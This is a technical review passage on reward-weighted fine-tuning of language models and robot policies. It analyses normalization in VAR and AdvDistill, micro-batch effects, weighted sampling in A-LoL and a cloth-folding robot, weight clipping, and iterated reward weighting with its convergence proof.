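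Netflix researchers have also tried a method with a baseline. On the company's technology blog, Chidambaram, Xu and colleagues described fine-tuning a recommender with weights based on advantages. For users whose total reward was above the median, they reported larger improvements than with reward-weighted imitation, PPO or DPO. The 2026 paper doesn't compare against this method, so its tables and sweep don't measure what a baseline would add.

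## Reward weights normalized over small batches of language model answers

Leaving the normalizer Z(x) out of the loss gave generous users extra weight in the recommendation models. In language model training, the same omission gives extra weight to easy prompts, because more of their sampled answers are correct. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) finds this bias in both rejection-sampling fine-tuning and GRPO with binary rewards.

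Correcting the bias requires estimating a property of each prompt from a few answers. *RLHF in an SFT Way* (Du, Li and colleagues) introduces Variational Alignment with Re-weighting (VAR), which uses the answers to other prompts in the batch. *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities in SLMs with Reward Guided Dataset Distillation* (Padarha) introduces AdvDistill, which uses eight answers to the same prompt. *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization* (Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues, 2025) uses no exponential or temperature, so it needs only the mean and spread of the rewards for each question.

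| Method | Weight before dividing | Divisor | Temperature | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAR | exp(r/β) | Estimate of Z(x) | β, value not given | 8 prompts with one answer each |
| AdvDistill | exp(A/τ), with A the standardized reward | Sum over the group | 0.5 | 8 answers to one prompt |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Reward minus the group's mean | Standard deviation of the group | None | Several conversations about one question |

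### VAR: a normalizer from other prompts' answers

VAR uses the usual reward-tilted target, with temperature β and the model before training, π_ref, as the original distribution. Unlike AWR and AWAC, it keeps the normalizer Z(x) in the loss and weights each answer by exp(r/β)/Z(x). The normalizer is the average of exp(r/β) over π_ref's answers to the prompt, so an answer of typical quality gets a weight of roughly 1 whether the prompt is easy or hard.

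A batch of eight prompts with one answer each contains nothing to average over for any single prompt. Du and colleagues therefore use all eight answers as if the model had written them for the same prompt. For each prompt xᵢ in a batch of B, their Algorithm 1 computes

Ẑ(xᵢ) = (1/B) Σⱼ exp(r(xᵢ, yⱼ)/β) · π_ref(yⱼ | xᵢ).

With B = 8, this takes 64 reward scores and 64 probabilities, and 56 of each are for a prompt matched with the answer to a different prompt.

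The factor π_ref(yⱼ | xᵢ) is unusual. If the answers were sampled from the reference model, a plain average of exp(r/β) would estimate Z(x), because common answers would already appear more often. Multiplying by π_ref would count their probability twice. Du and colleagues justify the factor by assuming that the answers in a batch are spread uniformly over all possible texts. Then Ẑ is on average Z(x) divided by the number of possible texts, which is the same constant for every prompt. Real batches don't satisfy this assumption, because they contain eight sensible answers, only one of which fits the prompt.

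### Algorithm 1 on a batch of two prompts

What follows is an analysis of the formula as printed, and Du and colleagues report no such failure in their experiments. Let s be the share of the sum in Ẑ(xᵢ) that comes from the prompt's own answer. The weight is then

w = B · s / π_ref(yᵢ | xᵢ).

The reward affects the weight only through s. If the answer's own term dominates the sum, s is close to 1, the reward nearly cancels, and the weight is about B divided by the answer's probability.

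In this example, two prompts each have one answer of a few dozen tokens, and β = 1. After its own prompt, answer 1 has a log-probability of −50 and answer 2 has −60. After the wrong prompt, they have −85 and −90. Answer 2 has a reward of 0 after its own prompt, and either answer has a reward of −3 after the wrong one. In the last two rows of the table, answer 2 is instead a reply of two or three words, with a log-probability of −3 after its own prompt and −12 after the wrong one.

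| Batch | Weight of answer 1 | Weight of answer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long answers, answer 1 has reward 2 | 1.0 × 10²² | 2.3 × 10²⁶ |
| Two long answers, answer 1 has reward −2 | 1.0 × 10²² | 2.3 × 10²⁶ |
| Answer 2 is very short, answer 1 has reward 2 | 4.8 × 10⁷ | 40 |
| Answer 2 is very short, answer 1 has reward −2 | 8.8 × 10⁵ | 40 |

With two long answers, changing the reward of answer 1 from 2 to −2 has no effect. If both prompts had the same true Z(x), answer 1 should get 7.4 times the weight of answer 2 when answer 1 has a reward of 2. Instead, answer 2 gets 22,000 times the weight of answer 1 because answer 2 is 10 nats less probable. Longer answers are usually less probable, so these weights mostly favor longer answers.

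The short reply is fairly probable even after the wrong prompt, so its term dominates the normalizer for prompt 1. The weight of answer 1 then depends on its reward again, falling by a factor of 55 when the reward drops from 2 to −2. But the weight also depends on how probable the short reply is. With the same reward, answer 1 weighs about 200 trillion times less than it did when batched with a long answer.

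Weights like these would also overflow in standard 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, where the largest number is about e^88.7. With B = 8, this happens once an answer's log-probability falls below about −87. If the model gives each token a probability of about 60%, an answer of roughly 170 tokens reaches that point.

In the published training curves, validation reward rises smoothly and gradually to a steady level. Models that started from ordinary fine-tuning kept about the same output length after VAR, although the printed weights would favor long answers. The experiments therefore probably used something other than the printed formula. Averaging the log-probability over an answer's tokens would keep the numbers in a normal range, but neither the main text nor the appendix mentions it. The paper also contains a second version of the weight, proportional to π_ref(y | x) exp(r/β), with the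 probability in the numerator. Dividing that by Ẑ gives w = B · s, which lies between 0 and B.

Either change removes the enormous weights but leaves the cancellation. Suppose the program uses average token probabilities, with 0.5 for the right answer and 0.3 for an answer to the other prompt. The two-prompt batch then gives answer 1 a weight of 3.98 when its reward is 2 and 3.28 when its reward is −2, although exp(r) differs by a factor of 55. Answer 1's own term dominates the normalizing sum here because the off-topic answer has such a low reward.

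How much of the reward's effect remains depends on β. When r/β changes, the logarithm of the printed weight changes by 1 − s times as much, where s is the answer's share of the sum. In a batch of eight equally probable answers, an own answer that scores 5β above the off-topic ones makes up 95% of the sum, so only 5% of the reward's effect remains. If the gap is β, it makes up 28% and 72% of the effect remains. Du and colleagues give no value for β, so readers can't tell which case applied.

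### VAR's results and batch-size ablation

Du and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen models on 8,500 examples from OffsetBias, a preference dataset, and tested their helpfulness and harmlessness on about 8,200 conversations. The table shows the average score from a reward model. SFT (supervised fine-tuning) means that the model first went through ordinary likelihood training.

| Model | Before training | DPO | VAR | SFT, then DPO | SFT, then VAR |
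|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 25.9 | 45.7 | 57.4 | 63.0 | 65.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 37.7 | 59.5 | 62.1 | 68.0 | 68.3 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 44.2 | 65.4 | 68.0 | 61.8 | 67.7 |
| Qwen 2.5, 14B | 36.6 | 57.0 | 66.9 | 68.0 | 69.2 |

The same reward model set the training weights and graded the test answers, which probably inflated VAR's scores. With GPT-4 as a separate judge, VAR had an average win rate of 71% on the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 49% for DPO. VAR also scored close to GRPO and took much less time to train. On Qwen2.5-3B, VAR scored 67.3 and took 42 minutes per epoch, while GRPO scored 68.2 and took 2 hours 54 minutes. On Llama 3.2 3B, VAR scored 61.5 and GRPO 60.3.

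VAR beats DPO in most cases, but the tables have no row for ordinary fine-tuning alone, so they don't show how much the reward weights add to plain likelihood training on the same answers. If the reward largely cancels, VAR and plain likelihood training would have similar results.

The benchmark experiments have a similar gap. Du and colleagues took 10,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a dataset with four answers to each prompt from various language models, and applied a best-of-four filter, keeping the answer with the highest average rating. With one answer per prompt, the weights could only change how much each prompt counted. Qwen2.5-7B's average score on four benchmarks rose from 61.8 to 68.4, compared with 57.4 for DPO. The model's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 86.1% to 74.3%, and most of the average gain came from BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, where accuracy rose from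 29.3% to 61.4%.

The ablation of the batch size used the same data:

| Answers used for Ẑ | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval | BigBench-Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 from the batch | 69.59 | 72.55 | 65.24 | 62.57 | 67.49 |
| 4 from the batch | 69.09 | 75.44 | 68.29 | 60.32 | 68.28 |
| 8 from the batch | 69.11 | 74.30 | 68.90 | 61.35 | 68.42 |
| 8 sampled for each prompt | 67.83 | 75.97 | 65.85 | 63.66 | 68.32 |

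Du and colleagues conclude that larger batches help slightly and that the method is robust even with two answers. The improvement from two to eight answers is 0.93 points, and nearly all of it comes from HumanEval, where the difference is six coding problems out of only 164. The changes on the other three benchmarks nearly cancel out.

In the last row, the program sampled eight answers to each prompt from the reference model, as the definition of Z(x) requires, and the result was about the same. Since the normalizer performed about as well with two off-topic answers as with eight relevant ones, it may be very robust, or it may have little influence on training. Shuffling the rewards among the examples, as in the *AWLS* control, would distinguish these explanations.

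### AdvDistill: a softmax over eight answers to one prompt

To avoid off-topic answers, Padarha has a teacher model, Qwen2.5-7B, write eight answers to each prompt, and it drops the prompt if none is correct. The reward is twice a correctness score, plus 1 if the answer follows the requested format. The correctness score runs from 0.5 to 1 for right answers and from −0.5 to 0 for wrong ones, and longer answers score lower in both cases. At equal length and format, a right answer therefore gets a reward 2 points higher than a wrong one.

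The method standardizes the eight rewards, giving A = (r − mean)/σ, and then computes

wᵢ = exp(Aᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(Aⱼ/τ).

The paper lists a "student" temperature of 0.5 among its settings, which is apparently τ. When rewards take only two values, the standardized gap between right and wrong answers depends only on how many of the eight answers are right, and is at least 2.

| Right answers out of eight | Weight of a right answer relative to a wrong one | Share of weight on right answers | ESS |
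|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 423 | 98.4% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 101 | 97.1% | 2.1 |
| 4 | 55 | 98.2% | 4.1 |
| 7 | 423 | 99.97% | 7.0 |

The weights are thus almost the same as a filter that keeps every right answer and gives each prompt the same total weight.

When all eight answers are right, standardization turns small differences in length into large differences in weight. Suppose the answers have 110, 130, and so on up to 250 tokens. Their rewards differ by at most 0.03, while a right and a wrong answer differ by 2 points. After standardization, the shortest answer gets 48% of the weight and the longest 0.1%. Without the division by σ, the eight weights would be nearly equal. All eight answers must often be right on easy data. The teacher answers 88.6% of GSM8K test questions correctly. If it does as well on the training questions and its eight answers to a question are independent draws, all eight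 are right on at least 38% of the training questions.

The loss has two other features that affect the balance. It averages the log-likelihood over each answer's tokens, so each token in an answer twice as long has half the influence. It also adds a penalty, with a coefficient of 0.5, that lowers the average token probability of wrong answers.

Padarha trained a 1.5B-parameter student and compared it with one trained by ordinary fine-tuning on only the teacher's highest-scoring answers.

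| Test set | Student before training | Fine-tuned on the best answers | AdvDistill | 7B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 42.5% | 72.9% | 91.5% | 88.6% |
| GSM-Plus (altered GSM8K questions) | 30.1% | 51.1% | 69.1% | 67.8% |
| OPEN-S1 (harder mathematics) | 13.5% | 14.7% | 22.8% | 26.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 15.9% | 30.1% | 23.6% | 37.5% |

The gains in mathematics are large, and the student outperforms its teacher on GSM8K, but these results do not isolate the effect of the weights. AdvDistill trained on up to eight answers per prompt and penalized wrong answers, while the baseline trained on one answer per prompt without a penalty. Padarha does not report runs with equal weights, another temperature or the penalty removed. Since the softmax is close to a filter on correct answers, much of the improvement could plausibly come from the greater variety of correct answers.

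The method did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on MMLU-Pro, and the student became much worse at following the requested format on datasets other than the two GSM ones. The method also took 43.5 GPU-hours, compared with 9.5 for the baseline. Padarha reports that a version with three answers per prompt took 22.5 GPU-hours, but does not report its accuracy.

### Linear weights with standardized rewards

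Mukherjee and colleagues report major gains in reward and language quality on short, fixed-length conversations, compared with methods built on ordinary fine-tuning and DPO. They criticize those methods for having extra settings to tune and for not optimizing the reward directly.

With standardized rewards, the weight on conversation i is

wᵢ = (rᵢ − mean)/σ,

with the mean and σ taken over the conversations about one question. The number of conversations limits how much the best one can count. Among k conversations, the largest possible weight is √(k − 1), which occurs when one beats k − 1 equal ones. This is 1.41 for three conversations and 2.65 for eight. An exponential weight has no such limit before normalization.

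The difference from AdvDistill is easiest to see on the four answers from the first section.

| Weights | Reward 1.0 | Reward 0.8 | Reward 0.5 | Reward 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax of standardized rewards, τ = 0.5 | 0.704 | 0.243 | 0.049 | 0.003 |
| Standardized rewards | 1.13 | 0.60 | −0.20 | −1.53 |

The softmax gives the best answer 2.9 times the weight of the second best, while linear weights give it 1.9 times. Linear weights are largest in magnitude for the worst answer, because its reward is furthest from the mean. Du and colleagues object to such negative weights because they leave the loss with no lower bound, so training can keep reducing it by making a bad answer less and less probable.

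Effective sample size (ESS) is not useful for standardized weights, because they sum to zero and so the formula gives an ESS of 0 for every group. Their squares sum to the group size k, so if the gradients are independent with equal variance, the weighted average over the group has the same variance as in ordinary fine-tuning.

When all the answers to a question have the same reward, standardized linear weights give the question no weight, as in GRPO, while a softmax still gives it full weight. AdvDistill therefore needs its rule that drops prompts with no correct answer.

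### How micro-batches change the weights

A batch for a large model often doesn't fit in one processor's memory, so the training program splits it into micro-batches and adds up their gradients before updating the model. If the program normalizes the reward weights within each micro-batch, the weights depend on how it split the batch.

A softmax over a single example always gives a weight of 1, so training becomes plain imitation without raising an error. Over two examples, the weights depend only on the difference between the rewards. The table shows four examples at τ = 0.3, with each weight as a share of the total for the whole batch.

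| Normalized over | Reward 0.9 | Reward 0.8 | Reward 0.2 | Reward 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 53% | 38% | 5% | 4% |
| Pairs (0.9, 0.8) and (0.2, 0.1) | 29% | 21% | 29% | 21% |
| Pairs (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2) | 47% | 44% | 6% | 3% |
| One at a time | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

In the second row, the example with a reward of 0.2 gets more weight than the one with 0.8 because it shares a micro-batch with a lower-reward example. For Gaussian rewards at ησ = 1, normalizing weights within random pairs raises the mean reward by only 0.36σ, compared with nearly 1σ in a large batch. Lowering the temperature cannot make up the difference, since even the greedy limit, which picks the better of each pair, raises the mean by only 0.56σ. The small-batch bias of self-normalized weights was negligible in AWAC's batches of 1,024, but it is the main effect here.

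VAR is also affected, because its B is the micro-batch size. With one example per micro-batch, Ẑ contains only that example's term, so the weight as printed is exactly 1/π_ref(y | x) regardless of the reward. AdvDistill avoids the problem by putting one prompt and all eight of its answers in each micro-batch, so each softmax is complete. It then adds up gradients over 16 micro-batches, so each update covers 16 prompts. If a data loader shuffled the answers individually and each was normalized alone, the same loss would train on right and wrong answers equally, apart from the separate penalty.

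To normalize weights over the batch, the program can collect the raw weights from all processors before dividing. This adds almost no work compared with computing gradients, because each example contributes one number. When the micro-batches run one after another, the program needs all the rewards before the first gradient computation. This is easy with a fixed dataset, because the program can compute every weight, and the mean weight of the whole dataset, before training starts.

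When new examples arrive during training, the program can divide the weights by a running mean instead. After each micro-batch, it updates the divisor m to 0.99m + 0.01 times the mean raw weight of that micro-batch. At ησ = 1 with one example per micro-batch, m has a typical error of about 9%, which is small next to the differences between the weights. A good example therefore still gets a larger weight than a bad one, even when the program processes them separately. When the rewards rise during training, the running mean lags and the weights are temporarily too large. Subtracting a baseline that follows the average reward reduces that lag.

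## A-LoL and a cloth-folding robot: sampling examples by weight

If the reward weights determine which examples enter a batch, splitting the batch cannot distort them. The program draws example i with probability pᵢ = wᵢ / Σⱼ wⱼ, where the sum covers the whole dataset, and trains on it with the ordinary, unweighted loss.

### The same expected gradient with less noise

If gᵢ is the gradient of example i, the expected gradient of one draw is

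Σ pᵢgᵢ = Σ wᵢgᵢ / Σ wⱼ.

Drawing examples uniformly and multiplying their losses by the weights gives an average gradient of (1/N) Σ wᵢgᵢ. This differs from the average gradient under sampling by weight only by a constant factor, the mean weight of the dataset.

Weighted losses and weighted sampling differ in gradient noise. With weighted losses, many examples in a batch have tiny weights, so their gradients are computed but contribute almost nothing. With weighted sampling, every example in the batch has the same weight. If the size of a gradient is unrelated to its weight and the average gradient is near zero, the gradient estimate from weighted losses has N/ESS times the variance of the estimate from weighted sampling. For Gaussian rewards in a large dataset, that factor is 2.7 at ησ = 1 and 55 at ησ = 2.

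An, Ying and Zhu (2020) showed in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* that this noise can change which minimum training reaches. In their example, one group makes up 10% of the data but should count for 60%, so weighted losses multiply its gradients by 6. The model has a single parameter, with a better minimum at 1 and a worse one at −1. Their stability conditions allow a learning rate of up to 2 at the better minimum with weighted sampling, but only 0.33 with weighted losses. At a learning rate of 0.5, a run with weighted losses started close to the better minimum and jumped to the worse one within a few steps, while a run with weighted sampling stayed near the better one. The analysis covers plain stochastic gradient descent, and Adam would make the jumps smaller.

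The choice between sampling examples by weight and weighting their losses often matters less in practice. *Decoupled Prioritized Resampling for Offline RL* (2023) compared the two on simulated locomotion. With one way of setting the priorities, the total scores were 734 for sampling and 740 for weighted losses, and with another they were 707 and 705. The results differed on a pair of pen-handling tasks, where a few very high returns produced extremely large weights. Sampling did well there, but weighted losses did not reach a meaningful score. The paper hypothesizes that the huge weights acted like changes in the learning rate.

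### The dataset's ESS stays the same

Weighted sampling removes the noise that uneven weights add to each batch, but it adds no new examples. The ESS of the whole dataset depends only on the weights, so it is the same whether they are used for sampling or in the loss. 1/ESS is the probability that two independent weighted draws pick the same example.

With 100,000 examples, Gaussian rewards and ησ = 2, the ESS is about 1,800, so a batch of 256 sampled by weight contains about 18 pairs of identical examples. An example whose reward is three standard deviations above the mean comes up about 55 times in 100,000 draws, and one with an average reward about once in 740,000.

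A weighted loss would use the high-reward example once per pass with a weight of 55, so both methods give it the same total weight on average, and both can lead the model to memorize it. Sampling may make memorization worse, because Adam and gradient clipping limit the effect of one very large gradient but do little to limit 55 ordinary ones. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) warns that resampling can make the model overfit the repeated examples and leave out others that are still useful.

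### The folding robot

The LeHome Challenge 2026 asked teams to fold tops, long pants and shorts with a two-armed robot, in simulation and then on a real machine. Larchenko (2026), in *Learning to Fold*, describes the system that won the simulation round. Its policy, a large model that turns camera images into arm movements, kept collecting new episodes in the simulator while it trained. About every 1,000 training steps, the program recomputed the advantage A of every recorded frame and set

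P(frame) ∝ exp(clip(A, −2, 2)).

The largest possible ratio between the weights of two frames is e⁴ ≈ 55. Larchenko divides the advantages by one overall standard deviation before clipping them, so the sharpness is ησ = 1. If the advantages are Gaussian with mean zero, the clip changes the weights of only 2.3% of the frames at each end. The ESS is then 49% of the dataset, compared with 37% without the clip, and the weighting raises the mean advantage by 0.89σ instead of 1σ.

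With weighted losses, the batch of 192 frames would therefore have been about as noisy as an ordinary batch of 94. Sampling also saved computation, because the program rarely loaded images of low-weight frames.

The policy folded 79.63% of the garments successfully, 6.1 points ahead of the second of 62 teams. This result is weak evidence about the sampler alone, because Larchenko ran no ablation of it and the policy also received the advantage as an input, which pushed it toward good actions at deployment. Larchenko used only half of the predicted value as the baseline because the predictions were noisy. This tends to give garments the policy already folds well a higher average advantage, so the sampler probably favored them somewhat.

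Training drew about 58 million frames (300,000 steps of 192 frames each) from a pool of episodes that held 4.3 million frames by the end, so many frames were repeated. To keep the data fresh, the program cut the sampling share of each set of episodes by 2% per iteration, down to a floor. The policy still learned details specific to the simulator. Shrinking the camera images in two steps instead of one, a change almost invisible to people, significantly reduced its success rate. Repeated frames may have contributed to this sensitivity, but training only on simulated images could have caused it on its own.

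For the final on a real robot, where the system finished second, Larchenko had no reward signal and set the sampling weights by hand. Frames in which a person took over to correct the robot got the highest weight, and the weight fell to zero over the five seconds before each takeover.

### Correcting the auxiliary losses

The folding network also predicts the chance that the current attempt will succeed, how far the fold has progressed and which garment is in view. These predictions should reflect the recorded data rather than the mix of frames the sampler draws. Suppose half the frames from a certain situation lead to success, with an advantage of +1, and half lead to failure, with an advantage of −1. The sampler draws the successful frames 7.4 times as often, so without a correction the network would learn an 88% chance of success instead of 50%. The program computes advantages partly from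 the predicted chance of success, so the error would also affect later sampling.

Larchenko therefore multiplies the auxiliary losses of each frame by

cᵢ = 1/(N pᵢ Tᵢ),

where N is the number of frames, pᵢ is the frame's sampling probability and Tᵢ is the length of its episode. Dividing by pᵢ cancels the sampling on average, and dividing by Tᵢ stops long episodes from counting more than short ones. The loss on the robot's actions ignores cᵢ.

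The correction moves the noise to the auxiliary losses. With Gaussian advantages, the factors 1/pᵢ alone reduce the ESS of these losses to about 41% of the batch. Hu avoids this by drawing two batches, one for the policy, sampled in proportion to a function of the advantage, and one for the value estimates, sampled uniformly. This takes more computation per step, but neither batch needs correction weights.

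### A-LoL: sampling by positive advantage

Baheti, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Leftover Lunch*, applied weighted sampling to language models. Their method, Advantage-Leftover Lunch (A-LoL), treats a whole answer as one action and works in four steps:

1. Ordinary fine-tuning produces a reference model.
2. A small added network learns to predict the reward that the reference model's own answer to a prompt would get. This is the baseline.
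3. The program discards every training answer whose reward is below the baseline.
4. It samples the remaining answers in proportion to their advantage.

This gives the hinge-shaped weights max(0, A), with no exponential and no temperature.

The main experiment used LLaMA-7B and a dataset of conversations with an assistant, keeping only the answers that people had preferred to an alternative. About 33% of these answers had a negative advantage. Baheti and colleagues read the 50 with the lowest advantages and found 26 unsafe, with offensive statements or malicious advice. In a second experiment, on Reddit replies, 36% of upvoted replies and 48% of downvoted ones had a negative advantage. The baseline is probably a rough estimate, since in the assistant experiment its network learned from answers to only 280 prompts.

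The published algorithm samples examples in proportion to A and then multiplies the loss by A again, so the effective weight is A². An answer with an advantage of 1 counts four times as much as one with 0.5, instead of twice as much. For Gaussian advantages with mean zero, this lowers the ESS from 32% of the dataset to 17% and raises the gain from 1.25σ to 1.6σ.

In the sampler ablation, weighted sampling reached a higher reward than random sampling, whether or not random sampling set negative advantages to zero. But if both methods kept A in the loss, they trained toward different targets, so the improvement may come from sharper weights rather than less noise.

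The table shows the average reward on about 8,200 test conversations, scored by a larger reward model than the one used in training. Each trained method was run with three random seeds.

| Method | Average reward | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 44.7 | 51 |
| More ordinary fine-tuning | 51.9 | 43 |
| Weighted by reward, no baseline | 54.8 | 43 |
| A-LoL without the probability ratio | 56.4 | 41 |
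| A-LoL | 57.3 | 42 |
| DPO | 58.6 | 67 |
| PPO | 48.0 | 17 |

The version without the probability ratio, which is closest to plain reward weighting, scored 4.5 points above ordinary fine-tuning. Adding the baseline and discarding weak answers together account for about 1.6 of those points. DPO scored highest but wrote much longer answers. When people compared the models' answers with the dataset's preferred answers on safety, a variant of A-LoL won 63% of 49 judgments and DPO won 53% of 43. These are too few judgments to show a difference between the two methods.

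On Reddit, the reward was the sum of five scores, including fluency, safety and the chance of an upvote. A-LoL raised the average reward from 2.93 to 3.15 for models trained on upvoted replies and from 2.87 to 3.14 for models trained on downvoted ones. The models trained on downvoted replies nearly matched the others, as one would hope from a filter, but the test used the same scoring functions as the training.

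*EmoDistill* (2026), which trains language models to negotiate, used A-LoL as a baseline. Its method also learns from answers with negative advantages, and a setting controls how strongly they count. With an intermediate setting, it achieved higher utility than A-LoL on one negotiation dataset. Discarding weak answers may therefore waste some information, as in the comparisons of filtering with GRPO.

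### A-LoL clips a probability ratio

A-LoL multiplies the loss on each answer by a ratio, the answer's probability under the model being trained divided by its probability under the reference model, and clips this ratio to between 0.1 and 1.9. The ratio starts at 1 for every answer and changes as the model learns. Unlike a reward weight, it does not depend directly on the reward.

If each token in a 40-token answer becomes 2% more probable, the answer's ratio rises to 2.2. Baheti and colleagues found that 66% of the ratios were above 1.9 and 23% were below 0.1, so clipping set about nine in ten ratios to one of these limits. An answer whose probability has risen enough to reach the upper limit then counts 19 times as much as one whose probability has fallen to the lower limit, whatever their rewards. Without clipping, training broke down with invalid loss values. Computing a separate ratio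 for each token reduced the clipped share to 24% and produced more varied answers.

### Clipping the exponent and clipping the weight

The folding system clips the exponent and AWR clips the weight. For an upper limit, the two are equivalent, because min(exp(a), C) = exp(min(a, ln C)). The table puts several limits on the same scale, including those of long-horizon temperature scaling (described below).

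| Method | Upper limit on the exponent | Upper limit on the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon temperature scaling, images | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Folding robot | 2 | 7.4 |
| AWR | 3.0 | 20 |
| Long-horizon temperature scaling, text | 3 | 20 |
| IQL | 4.6 | 100 |

Clipping the exponent prevents numerical overflow and makes it easy to set a lower limit. The folding system's limit of −2 keeps every frame's weight at or above about 0.14, which also bounds the correction factors for the auxiliary losses. Without a lower limit, a frame with a very poor advantage would almost never be sampled, but when it was, its correction factor would be very large.

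The order of clipping and scaling also matters. Clipping A/τ to [−2, 2] limits the ratio between weights to e⁴ ≈ 55 at any temperature. Clipping A to [−2, 2] and then dividing by τ = 0.5 allows a ratio of up to e⁸ ≈ 3,000. The order makes no difference in the folding system, which uses a temperature of 1.

Long-horizon temperature scaling shows a log-weight clip in language model training. Language models usually make their output less random by sharpening the probabilities of each next token, which can distort the probabilities of whole texts. Shih, Sadigh and Ermon (2023), in *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling*, give the example of a model that chooses "tap cabinet", "tap door" or "close door" with probability 0.3 each. Sharpening one token at a time favors the two answers that begin with "tap". Their method instead trains the model to match p(x)^(1/T), where p(x) is the original probability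 of the whole text and T is a sampling temperature below 1. The training weight is

w = exp(min(((1 − T)/T) · log p(x) − b, c)).

The log-probability replaces the reward, the inverse temperature is η = (1 − T)/T, and b is the average of the exponent over the data. A text whose exponent equals b has a weight of 1, so the cap c limits how much more weight any text can get than an average one. Shih and colleagues acknowledge that clipping adds bias but lowers variance.

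The GPT-2 experiments weighted each token by the probability of only the next eight tokens, with T = 0.95 and c = 3. This gives an inverse temperature of 0.053, so an eight-token passage reaches the cap only if its log-probability is 57 nats above the average. Log-probabilities cannot exceed zero, so the average loss would have to be at least 7 nats per token, far worse than GPT-2's usual loss. The cap probably never took effect, because the short horizon already kept the weights moderate.

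The cap was much tighter in the image experiments, which used c = 0.5 and values of T between 0.99 and 0.999. At T = 0.99, an image reaches the cap when its log-probability is 50 nats above the average, or 0.016 nats for each of its 3,072 color values. Most images that are noticeably more probable than average would then get the same weight, as in AWR at a low temperature.

The largest GPT-2 model that Shih and colleagues trained improved from 29.0% to 31.7% on multiple-choice analogy questions whose options shared a first word. The method had the highest accuracy in four of six combinations of model size and question type, but it did not improve MAUVE, a measure of how closely generated text resembles human text. They report no runs with other values of c.

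## Reward weighting repeated over several rounds of fresh samples

Sampling by weight only reuses examples in the dataset. A model that generates its own examples can produce new samples after each weighted update, score them, and train on them with new weights. Several gently weighted rounds can reach a higher reward than a single sharply weighted round can. However, unless something keeps the model close to its starting point, each round concentrates its outputs further until it produces only the best-scoring one.

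### How the rounds add up

Let π₀ be the original model, and suppose that training fits the weighted target exactly in every round. Samples from the model after one round already reflect the factor exp(ηr), so weighting them again multiplies by the same factor:

π₁ ∝ π₀ exp(ηr), π₂ ∝ π₁ exp(ηr) ∝ π₀ exp(2ηr), and after k rounds π_k ∝ π₀ exp(kηr).

With ideal fitting, k rounds at inverse temperature η therefore produce the same distribution as one round at kη. For the four answers in the first section, six rounds at τ = 0.3 give the same result as one round at τ = 0.05, and both put 98% of the probability on the best answer.

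The two routes differ in how many samples they need. With Gaussian rewards, each round raises the mean reward by ησ² and leaves the spread unchanged, so every round has the same ESS fraction. The table shows several ways to gain 3σ. The last column is the total number of samples needed for an ESS of 200 in every round.

| Rounds | Sharpness ησ per round | ESS fraction per round | Total samples |
|---|---|---|---|
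| 1 | 3 | 0.012% | 1,620,000 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 10.5% | 3,800 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 57% | 1,400 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 78% | 1,540 |
| 12 | 0.25 | 94% | 2,550 |

Beyond about four rounds, the ESS fraction improves too little to justify the extra samples. Sampling error also accumulates, because each round starts from a model that carries the errors of the previous rounds. If these errors are independent, their variances add, so each of k rounds needs about k times the ESS of a single-round run to reach the same final accuracy. With this requirement, three or four rounds need the fewest total samples for a gain of 3σ.

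Best-of-n selection also compounds across rounds. The best of 4 samples, each of which was itself the best of 4, is the best of 16. Three rounds of best-of-4 therefore match one round of best-of-64, using 12 samples per prompt instead of 64.

A KL limit on each round, as in REPS, does not limit the total change. For Gaussian rewards, k rounds that each reach a limit of ε nats leave the model k²ε nats from the original. A round at ησ = 0.5 moves the model by 0.125 nats, so six such rounds leave it 4.5 nats away, and ten rounds at 0.1 nats leave it 10 nats away.

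### Why a fixed dataset cannot do this

Each round needs new samples and new reward scores. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) used 10,000 generated images in each weighted round. At the paper's figure of 4 seconds per image on one A100 GPU, generating them takes about 11 GPU-hours. A round takes even more resources if people supply the scores or a physical robot collects the data.

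Training repeatedly on a fixed dataset does not have the same effect as drawing fresh samples each round. If the weights stay at exp(ηr), the target stays the same, and a second pass only fits it more closely. Raising the weights to exp(kηr) gives the same target as k fresh rounds, but the effective sample size (ESS) then falls as it would in a single round with those weights.

Fresh samples help because the model's output improves with each round. After five rounds at ησ = 0.5, the average reward is 2.5σ above the original mean, and 31% of new samples score more than 3σ above that mean, compared with 0.13% of the original data.

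Even with fresh sampling, an answer that the model never generates gets no reward and no weight. Black and colleagues found that the original image model never succeeded on prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike". Results on such prompts improved only because training on other prompts carried over to them.

### The convergence proof

Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, proved that repeated reward weighting finds the best possible policy under certain conditions. They weight each action by its return, with no exponential. The new policy is

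π_{n+1}(a | s) = π_n(a | s) Q_n(s, a) / V_n(s),

where Q_n is the expected return after action a in state s, and V_n is the average of Q_n over the policy's actions.

If each episode has only one action, the average return after an update is E[Q²]/E[Q], which equals V + Var(Q)/V. A variance cannot be negative, so the policy never gets worse, and it improves whenever its actions differ in value. Štrupl and colleagues extend this result to longer episodes and show that improvement stops only at an optimal policy.

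The proof relies on strong assumptions:

- All rewards are positive, which may require adding a constant to them.
- The state and action spaces are compact (closed and bounded), and rewards and transitions vary continuously.
- The initial policy gives every action some probability.
- The policy can take any form in every state, so no neural network has to compromise between states.
- The update uses exact expected returns.

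With finitely many states and actions, the gap to the optimum shrinks in the long run by at least a constant factor per round, but it can shrink more slowly when actions are continuous.

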